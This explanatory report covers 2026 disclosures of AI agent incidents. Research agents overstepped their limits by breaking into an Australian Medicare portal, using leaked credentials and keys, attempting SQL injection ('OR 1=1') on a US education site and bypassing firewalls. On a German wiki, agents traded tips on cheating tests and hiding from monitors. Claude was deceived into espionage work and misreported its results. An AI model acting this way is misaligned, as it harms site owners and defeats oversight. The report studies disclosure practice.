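Anthropic said it had informed the affected parties. It also conceded that the behaviour was more severe than anything it had observed and reported in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model. Neither Gallagher and colleagues nor ITPro mentions Anthropic telling a government body about the four cases.

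Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found these hacks "because they started looking for them", and that nobody knew how common such hacking was. The order of events supports him. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI identify its own agents, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic found the fourth case only because it was gathering records for METR. The April breaches might have stayed unknown if Hugging Face had not disclosed its own.

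TechRadar also lists Meta and Google among the companies that disclosed unauthorised agent actions. Google took four months to confirm its Gemini breach, and may have discovered it late or decided to say nothing.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that is largely dormant and open for anyone to edit. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used it as a message board. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Other press accounts give somewhat higher totals. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it. They exchanged tips on cheating in tests and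 hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but this does not fully address the allegation about executives. The researchers noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. They took this as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. If they are right, OpenAI knew about the wiki by about 2 July, more than a week before the break-in at Hugging Face.

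OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the edits. It described the case as misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to follow its operators' intentions, and as similar to cases it had already disclosed. It also said the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. The agents had not broken into anything of great value, and unwanted posts on a neglected wiki are more like spam than a break-in. But moderators had to clean up after the agents, and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

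European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received a report, but he would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question". It matters because a July report would mean that OpenAI told the Commission about the wiki while leaving Congress's question unanswered, whereas a September report might have been prompted only by a call from Reuters. Nolan gives the EU deadline for reporting serious incidents as 15 days, though whether the wiki edits qualified is a separate legal question.

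### Dates compared

| Case | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notification | Publication | First to speak publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; US authorities apparently by 23 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: accounts on other services | 9–13 July 2026 | From 20 July | Account or service owners, no dates given | 28 July | OpenAI and Modal, on the same day |
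| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | Late July | No date in the press accounts | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January 2026 | August | Affected parties, no date given | September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 11 May–2 July 2026 | About 2 July, if the researchers are right | European Commission, by 7 September | Early September | Researchers and Reuters |

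Anthropic took months longer than OpenAI to discover its cases, but it disclosed them before anyone else did. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack within nine days and acknowledged it a day later, after the victim had already disclosed it. The wiki case is the only one here that a developer may have known about for about two months before the public did.

### The hundred notifications and OpenAI's framework

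Soon after the wiki story, Reuters, relying on six independent investigators, reported that OpenAI's agents had left messages on ten more websites. ITPro's summary lists a high-school teacher's chemistry site, the personal pages of Polish technology workers and a university's link shortener. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing its agents' past activity in order of severity, and that this kind of spam was a lower priority.

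MeriTalk reports that by 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations, including some government bodies. By 1 October it had notified more than 100 and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to a Reuters report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The increase probably reflects progress in the search more than a surge in bad behaviour, since most of the notices concerned past activity. OpenAI expected the review to take months, so the total was likely to rise further.

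OpenAI said it was notifying organisations when its models may have bypassed security controls or made a service less available, and when misaligned behaviour had harmed a site in some other way. Such harm can include what the company calls "agent spam", posts that alter a site and that its owner has to clean up. OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations it notifies when this is needed to protect them, and leaves them free to speak publicly. That is a reasonable way to treat victims, but the policy, as MeriTalk describes it, covers website owners. A government would therefore be notified under it only if it ran an affected site, and even then it might not learn that the same agents had also been on many other sites.

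In early September OpenAI said that it would publish a framework within weeks for disclosing misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use. Its August report had outlined an internal procedure with levels of severity and named decision-makers. The procedure includes "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate" but does not mention notifying governments. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that a voluntary framework has its limits and that lawmakers should widen the existing laws. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask every developer how often its internal models overstepped their limits in the past year, and how many of those events it disclosed to any government. The answers would be more useful than any one company's framework because they would include events that the companies had judged too minor to publish.

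The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Commission has not said publicly whether the requests are informal or have the force of a formal decision, and as of mid-October it had not accused either company of a violation.

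## Models that entered government systems in Australia and the United States

When OpenAI reviewed old logs after the Hugging Face attack, it also found visits to government websites. In the most serious case, a model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The public knows more about the notification for this breach than about any other notification, because the government later released almost 100 pages of officials' emails and text messages.

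### How the model got into the Medicare portal

In training, OpenAI gives its models research questions like those users might ask, so that they learn to find and interpret published information. One model had to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to IT-Online, which quotes OpenAI's statement of 29 September at length, the model was experimental and the company did not intend to release it. It ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

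The model tried and failed to get non-public data on the spending figure from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), then turned to the Medicare portal. It found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or a password. It used this opening to search source code and technical settings for the figure. The portal holds no individual medical or financial records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but the model did see aggregate statistics and file names that were not public.

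Services Australia did not notice the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. Australian ministers had good reason to complain about how OpenAI told them. However, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted a suggestion that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not written to the agency.

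### Ninety-seven days

Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled the officials' messages on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used them to build a timeline. The table follows that timeline in Australian Eastern Standard Time and adds one meeting from other press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
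|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The model enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 1 September | Sam Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister | 74 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
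| 17 September | The agency briefs Gallagher's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cyber officials hear of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI took at most 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to give notice of it. These figures are limits because its security team had written the breach up by 12 August but may have noticed it a little earlier. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and five more to reach the public. The TechRadar opinion piece gives 84 days from intrusion to notice, probably because it counts from the intrusion's date in California, 18 June, to the email's date in Australia. The gap is 83 days on either country's calendar.

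On 1 September Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister and defence minister, in person. They did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a report by Guardian Australia. OpenAI's security team had known about it for at least 20 days, but it is unclear whether Altman knew. If he did, he missed a chance to tell someone who could have alerted the whole government that day. If he didn't, the news had not reached him in nearly three weeks, much as news of the agents' message board had not reached OpenAI's incident leaders in June and July.

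### The email of 10 September

OpenAI sent its notice to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The five-paragraph message from the "OpenAI Security Team" reported a "security vulnerability", explained how a model had made the server carry out instructions, identified the affected web address, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

OpenAI sent its report to an inbox for security vulnerabilities, much as an independent researcher who had found a bug would have done. That choice is easier to understand because the portal did have a vulnerability. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had exploited it, which raised questions for ministers and possibly for the police. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's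 had not met this standard.

The choice of address caused little delay. Staff check the inbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, and found the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The wording may have done more harm. A message about a vulnerability goes to technicians, who test whether the flaw is real. Services Australia's technicians spent several days testing before anyone told a minister's office.

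The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about what the model had accessed. It said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials (such as passwords and keys). On 29 September, OpenAI said that the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". The email described a single small test file that the model had created on the server, whereas the later statement says that it "wrote files".

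An organisation that believes nobody took its credentials has less reason to replace them. Officials also seem to have relied on the mistaken assurance when briefing Gallagher. Their briefing document of 18 September said there was no evidence of access to credentials or data, in words close to the email's, and called the incident "low impact". Services Australia was still checking its logs against OpenAI's account at the time, so its officials may have had some grounds of their own for this assessment.

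OpenAI may have learned about the credentials only after 10 September, in which case the email was honest when the company sent it. That would still weaken its explanation for the delay, because OpenAI said it had waited so that it could give a full account, and the account was still incomplete after at least 29 days.

OpenAI's account also changed on a smaller point, whether staff had used AI to draft the email. When Aaron Violi, an opposition MP, asked Kwon about this at a parliamentary hearing, Kwon said he did not think so but would check. A few days later, according to Antena 3, Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final version.

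### Nine days inside the Australian government

The tabled documents are less flattering to the government than its public statements. The email arrived early on a Thursday, and staff read it on Friday afternoon. They began their first validation on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday with help from the agency's own penetration testers, who attack its systems to find weaknesses. They then rated the incident as low impact.

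The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, heard about the breach that Tuesday evening and contacted OpenAI's Australian team the next day. It then helped set up a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco, scheduled for 22 September, twelve days after the email. Gallagher's advisers learned of the breach on 17 September at what the documents call a "regular catchup". Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting the same day.

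Australia had opened an AI Safety Institute earlier in the year, and a hack by an AI model seemed to fall within its remit. On Saturday 19 September a staffer in Gallagher's office asked Garrett McDonald, who runs cybersecurity at Services Australia, whether the agency had involved the institute. He replied that the agency had not, because it had concentrated on verifying the breach and making sure that it had found everything. The staffer suggested sending the institute some advice on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

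Officials were also thinking about publicity. OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and said it would publish cases that were ready within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. A staffer in Gallagher's office wondered whether the Medicare breach would be among them. McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. For about a week, the Australian government wanted OpenAI to stay silent. It had better reasons than OpenAI had for its silence in August, since technicians were still repairing the portal's code and checking for further damage. The government told the public within a fortnight of the email.

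The government took nine days to tell the prime minister's office about the break-in, which is a long time. OpenAI took more than three times as long to tell the government, even though it knew from the start that the intruder was its own model.

### The other Australian websites

OpenAI's statement of 29 September covered three more public bodies. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool that gives visitors' browsers credentials for requesting data. The bureau's system returned configuration details, logs and records of internal jobs, as well as information about the website. OpenAI said the model had not accessed any individual's crime records.

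At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system, taking configuration details and aggregate survey results. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this the department had meant to make accessible. The agents used the key as if its exposure gave them permission, as other OpenAI agents had done with Hugging Face customers' login tokens in May.

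OpenAI judged the AIHW incident too minor to meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access", according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The company did acknowledge that its agents had tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls.

Outsiders had also seen those attempts. Transluce, an independent research lab, published its findings on 23 September, the same day as Albanese's announcement in New York time. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines public records from a free service that scans web addresses for threats. Agents had been using the service to reach pages they could not open directly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens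 to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), on 20 and 21 June a firewall at the AIHW blocked the agents' requests and their attempts to exploit weaknesses, so they fetched the file from a server the institute uses for testing. The file was public, but the agents had bypassed the site's controls against bots to get it.

OpenAI's criterion therefore seems to have depended on what its agents obtained, not on what they tried to do. That is defensible if the aim is to warn organisations that have lost something, but it leaves out failed attempts to get past an organisation's defences, which the organisation might well want to know about.

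The press accounts give a notification date only for Services Australia. OpenAI told ITPro that it had "notified the organizations" but gave no dates, and it is unclear whether the AIHW heard from OpenAI before Transluce published. In early October, Information Age reported that OpenAI had confirmed access to data on at least five federal and state websites, one more than the statement of 29 September lists. The fifth may be another New South Wales case, which OpenAI reported to the state government within 48 hours around the end of September, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*.

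### The apology and Kwon's testimony

When Albanese made the breach public, OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts". Five days later it apologised. In a blog post quoted by Smalley and Greig, the company said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept Australian agencies up to date. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* adds that OpenAI promised dedicated support for the affected agencies, money for cyber defences from a US$1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force to draw lessons from the incidents.

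Kwon repeated the apology in person on 6 October, before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. He added that it had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary disclosures and should probably have consulted more people.

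An earlier notice from OpenAI would have let Services Australia close the hole in August. Instead, the portal stayed online with the flaw for at least 34 days after OpenAI had documented it, and an outsider with worse intentions might have found the same way in. Early notices can be mistaken, and a company reviewing billions of test runs will come across many false alarms, but Services Australia could have checked a tentative report against its own logs, as it did within five days of the email.

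OpenAI had commercial reasons to apologise, since it is involved in building a large data centre on the edge of Sydney, but the apology came with changes that outsiders can partly test. OpenAI says it has replaced live internet access in those research environments with stored copies of web pages. It also says its current monitoring would have caught the June activity and alerted staff to review it. If so, the discovery lag for a similar case would now be hours or days. The 48-hour notice in New South Wales is an encouraging sign for the second lag, though OpenAI gave it while the Australian press and parliament were watching closely.

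At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable cases on Australian government websites.

### The Census Bureau, the SEC and the Department of Education

On 25 September, the day after Australians heard Albanese's announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also used American government websites in ways it had not intended. The New York Times first reported the story. The three main cases differ in what the agents did and who discovered it.

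At the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, agents used login credentials they had found online to get data that was already public, CNN reports. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, they took public information from two websites and reposted some of it on another site. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* reports that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to the SEC's data or systems. An SEC spokesperson confirmed that the agents had not reached anything non-public, according to The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites*. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to reporters.

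OpenAI presented both cases as results of its own review, but Transluce had helped. A Transluce spokesperson said the lab had found data on the open web with new details about some agent activity that was already known, and had passed it to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had notified the agencies that its models had "interacted with their sites in unusual ways", as quoted by The Daily Beast. That would be a fair summary of the SEC case, but it is a mild description of logging in to a government service with someone else's credentials. CNN dates the activity only to the summer, so outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI took to discover it or to notify the agencies.

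Only Transluce reported the failed attack on the Department of Education. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. The archive fetches and saves pages on request, and agents used this feature to reach sites indirectly. On 17 June they made more than 200,000 requests to a department website that publishes civil-rights data about schools. After trying unusual values for the state, such as 0, −1 and 999, they added "OR 1=1" to a request, an elementary attack called SQL injection. Because 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every record, and a badly built database may return them all.

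The agents had not been given a hacking task. Their requests match a question in Google's public test of web research. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors per pupil bullied because of their race. Any developer could use that test, so the match does not identify the developer. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests, but does not prove, that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI told the New York Times that it was still investigating.

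Transluce, an outside research group that had reconstructed the event from a foreign web archive, informed the department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt. OpenAI may have told the department separately. A department spokesperson said that the department's reviews had found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases.

Cable and colleagues also found agents probing the websites of the White House, the Justice Department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several state governments. The agents used the sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke the sites' rules, but did not try to hack them. At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 requests for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 contained attack code. Transluce does not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. It found no case in any of this material of agents obtaining non-public information.

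Transluce could see only traffic that passed through services with public records. In June, agents had created a disposable email address and tried to register an account with the scanning service, which lets account holders keep their scans private, so they may have done more there than outsiders can see. Transluce's first report listed attempts on the AIHW, a university library and a provider of US public data, but not the far more serious Medicare breach. OpenAI's logs recorded that breach, but OpenAI did not find it until August. Australia and the United States each got information from both the company and the researchers, and neither source would have been enough alone.

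### What Australia proposes

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review of the Medicare breach in September. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and announced it would legislate. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new AI safety regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

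The review recommends considering a requirement to report misaligned behaviour and hacks by AI agents within a fixed time, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). "Misaligned behaviour" could cover failed attempts like those at the AIHW, if the drafters choose to include them. The planned duties would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia. The security rules would cover all stages of a model's development, which matters because the model in the Medicare case was an internal prototype that no customer ever used.

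The government has not said how soon companies would have to report a breach. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, counted from when OpenAI documented the breach, Australia would have known by about 15 August, more than two weeks before Altman met Marles. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. Only the separate duties to maintain security controls and manage serious risks could shorten that period, by forcing developers to watch their models more closely.

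The recommendations also address the government's own delay. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, which reposts a press report, says agencies will get clearer rules on when to escalate an incident, because Services Australia took four days to bring in the Signals Directorate.

The review suggests a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm, which could undermine reporting by giving companies that might be prosecuted a reason to say as little as possible. The review therefore also recommends exploring protections for those who report incidents, near-misses and vulnerabilities, and HeadTopics says that companies reporting on time can expect some relief from penalties. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not address limits on how officials may use what a company tells them. Without such limits,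 a developer's lawyers would have good reason to recommend a cautious, uninformative notice like the one Services Australia received.

OpenAI will probably not be charged. Marles said in September that the breach raised questions about whether the company had broken the law, but in November the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

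OpenAI told the October hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting. In September, just after OpenAI's breach became public, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that the government meant to introduce a bill before the end of the year and pass it early in 2027. By November, the government planned to publish further details by the end of 2026 and bring the standards to parliament in 2027.

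## Published reports on hackers and propagandists who used the models

Developers were publishing accounts of how people misused their models more than two years before OpenAI had to tell Australia about a break-in by one of its own models. In these threat reports, companies describe customers they have banned for hacking, fraud or covert propaganda, often in enough detail to interest an intelligence agency. The reports are public, so hackers can read them too. The companies say much less about what they told governments before publication.

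### How a company makes a threat report

An investigation can start with an automatic alarm. Anthropic described its alarms to Congress in December 2025, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). It uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise suspicious requests, and YARA rules, which search for patterns known from earlier attacks. When either raises an alarm, a human investigator examines the account.

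Outside tips also help developers find misuse. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary group, led the company to a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The user was producing pro-Russian stories for a local radio station and passing them off as local journalism.

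The investigators then have to work out who the customer is, since chat logs can reveal a customer's plans without a name. In a case OpenAI published in February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused, but that the same user also had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says that investigators searched public sources and found online activity targeting dissidents and critics around the world that was consistent with some of the tactics the user had described.

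Anthropic often sees a propaganda campaign while its operators are still building it, before any social media company could. It cannot see the material once the operators post it elsewhere, so it relies on public research and other platforms' data to learn whether anyone read it.

Next, the company bans the accounts, gives some of its findings to authorities and other companies "where appropriate", and chooses which cases to publish. Most bans never appear as published cases. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking, while its threat reports describe dozens of operations of all kinds. Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". The reports are therefore a poor guide to how much abuse there is, though they give a fair picture of what the most ambitious abusers attempt.

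### The reports from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first joint findings on 14 February 2024, covering five state-linked groups. Two were Chinese, Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon, and one was Iranian, Crimson Sandstorm (SecureWorld, 2024). The others were a North Korean group and a Russian one. The groups used AI to research targets, trick people, write scripts and avoid detection. OpenAI closed their accounts and concluded that its models gave them "only limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, 2024). The two companies also published principles for handling such customers, which included blocking their accounts (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models*, 2024).

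By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). These cases included the phishing attempt on its own staff. OpenAI still found that abusers were using AI to speed up old methods, not to gain new offensive abilities.

The February 2026 report also covered fraudsters who posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose operators invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators also had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, which let OpenAI read about the precautions they were taking.

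Google publishes threat reports too, and OpenAI welcomed them in June 2025 for adding to what was known. Google has a wider view than a company that only runs a chatbot, which may see a phishing message being drafted but not its arrival in an email inbox. Royal Hansen, one of Google's security executives, told the December hearing that the company had used earlier forms of AI in Gmail, Chrome and its app store for almost a decade to find attackers without human involvement.

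Anthropic's first report, in March 2025, described a firm that sold political influence campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, covered a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. The November report covered one operation, GTG-1002.

The September 2026 report is much broader. It covers eight months of activity that Anthropic disrupted, including surveillance, biological misuse, weapons development and the copying of its models by rivals. Anthropic gave the groups in the report at least 39 labels, and Malpedia's catalogue page *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists 37 of them. Nine of the report's cases are influence operations.

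Anthropic was also far more worried than OpenAI had been in 2024. It reported intruders who completed breaches in two or three hours, and individuals who ran campaigns that would once have required a team. Governments had mostly learned from the first reports who was experimenting with chatbots. By 2026 Anthropic knew of thefts from victims it described by type, some of them government agencies, so a government had more to lose if it had to wait for publication.

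### GTG-1002

Anthropic labels the groups it tracks GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", and believes that one of them, GTG-1002, worked for the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the group's roughly 30 targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

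The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to ordinary open-source hacking software. They split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Claude also accepted their false claims that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests.

In one stretch of work described in the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a hole in a target's systems, writing code to exploit it and getting in. The human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours in a victim's database, where it copied scrambled passwords, created a hidden account and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. The human spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take.

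Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak, several requests came per second, faster than a person can type, so software was clearly sending them. The percentage is harder to assess because Anthropic does not explain how it weighed an hour of scanning against a decision to attack that took a minute. Measured by time, the human share in the first example was between 1 and 14%, but people's share of the judgment was much larger because they chose the targets and authorised the important steps.

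Claude also claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that several independent experts doubted how autonomous the attacks had been. The admission that Claude fabricated results supports some of that doubt, but it does not contradict the claim that Claude carried out most of the individual steps.

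Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and "coordinated with authorities". It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November.

By this account, Anthropic discovered the misuse within two weeks at most, then told at least one authority within about ten days. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia after documenting the Medicare breach. Anthropic's report was easier to make because it concerned someone else's crime.

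### The hearing in December 2025

On 26 November three Republican chairmen wrote to Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange to request testimony (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). In the letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, they wrote that the company had "reportedly" notified victims and coordinated with authorities. The committee oversees CISA, but it seems to have known no more about the private notices than was in the published report.

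Logan Graham testified for Anthropic on 17 December. He leads the team that tests what the company's models can do, while a separate Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse. Representative Josh Brecheen asked which division of the Department of Homeland Security to thank for working with Anthropic. Graham said he wasn't an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. Representative Dale Strong then asked what the department and CISA can see when hackers misuse AI tools, and Graham said he was not familiar with that either.

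Anthropic may have told the FBI or an intelligence agency instead, or given the committee a fuller answer in private. Brecheen had asked for an answer "without naming names". Still, three months after the attack, lawmakers had asked twice in public about their own department's part in it, and Graham could not tell them.

Graham was more forthcoming when Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. He said that the attackers had hidden their location behind a private network, split the work into harmless-looking pieces and deceived the model. Magaziner thought that a request to look for weaknesses should itself be flagged, but defenders routinely make the same request.

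The hearing also left unclear who the victims were. Magaziner spoke of an attack on US organisations, but Graham said in a written statement that the attackers targeted systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". If the government targets were all foreign, the authorities who most urgently needed to know were outside the United States, and Anthropic has not said whether it told them.

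Graham asked for stronger channels between AI developers and the government, like those in other critical industries. When Representative Troy Carter asked whether the two sides were sharing intelligence at a comfortable rate, Graham answered, "It should always happen faster and more." Hansen and another witness urged Congress to renew a 2015 law, due to expire on 30 January 2026, that protects companies when they share technical evidence of cyberattacks.

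### What defenders and outsiders could check

Security researchers immediately complained that the GTG-1002 report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as an internet address or a malicious file, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* says they are the main thing missing, because good incident reports usually include them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, told CyberScoop that the attack techniques were "all off-the-shelf" and that the report left outsiders little to verify. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical information and got no answer, according to a repost by DigitPatrox.

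Graham testified that Anthropic had collected indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other frontier developers with which it has agreements. This helped those developers look for the same people on their own platforms. But a chemical company that was not among the partners could not search its records for the intruders. Anthropic had already said that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. It thought the new element was how an AI system coordinated those tools.

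The 2026 report lists indicators for several cases, including attackers' internet addresses, domains and Telegram groups, and it names the malware in the Russian espionage case. The complaint is therefore much weaker for those cases.

Outsiders are less able to check who was responsible. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored GTG-1002. Graham cited technical evidence from the network that hid the attackers, a set of targets that matched known Chinese interests, and working hours that matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. The hours suggest that the attackers were in China or pretending to be, but do not show who sponsored them. The technical evidence may be stronger, but Anthropic has not published it.

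Some later attributions are easier to test. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the radio operation in Bangui. Anthropic links another set of cases to Russian espionage, and in July 2026 Microsoft had separately described the same method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. OpenAI found that an account in one suspected Chinese campaign had posted images from an earlier one, but wrote that this was not enough to prove a connection, and that caution makes its firmer attributions more believable.

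### Which customers the reports leave out

A list of banned accounts cannot show how many abusers the company missed. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think-tanks, using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use Claude at the owner's expense. The activist's malicious requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners, and the attacks broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic eventually found both, but the cases show that an abuser can pass as a legitimate customer for weeks.

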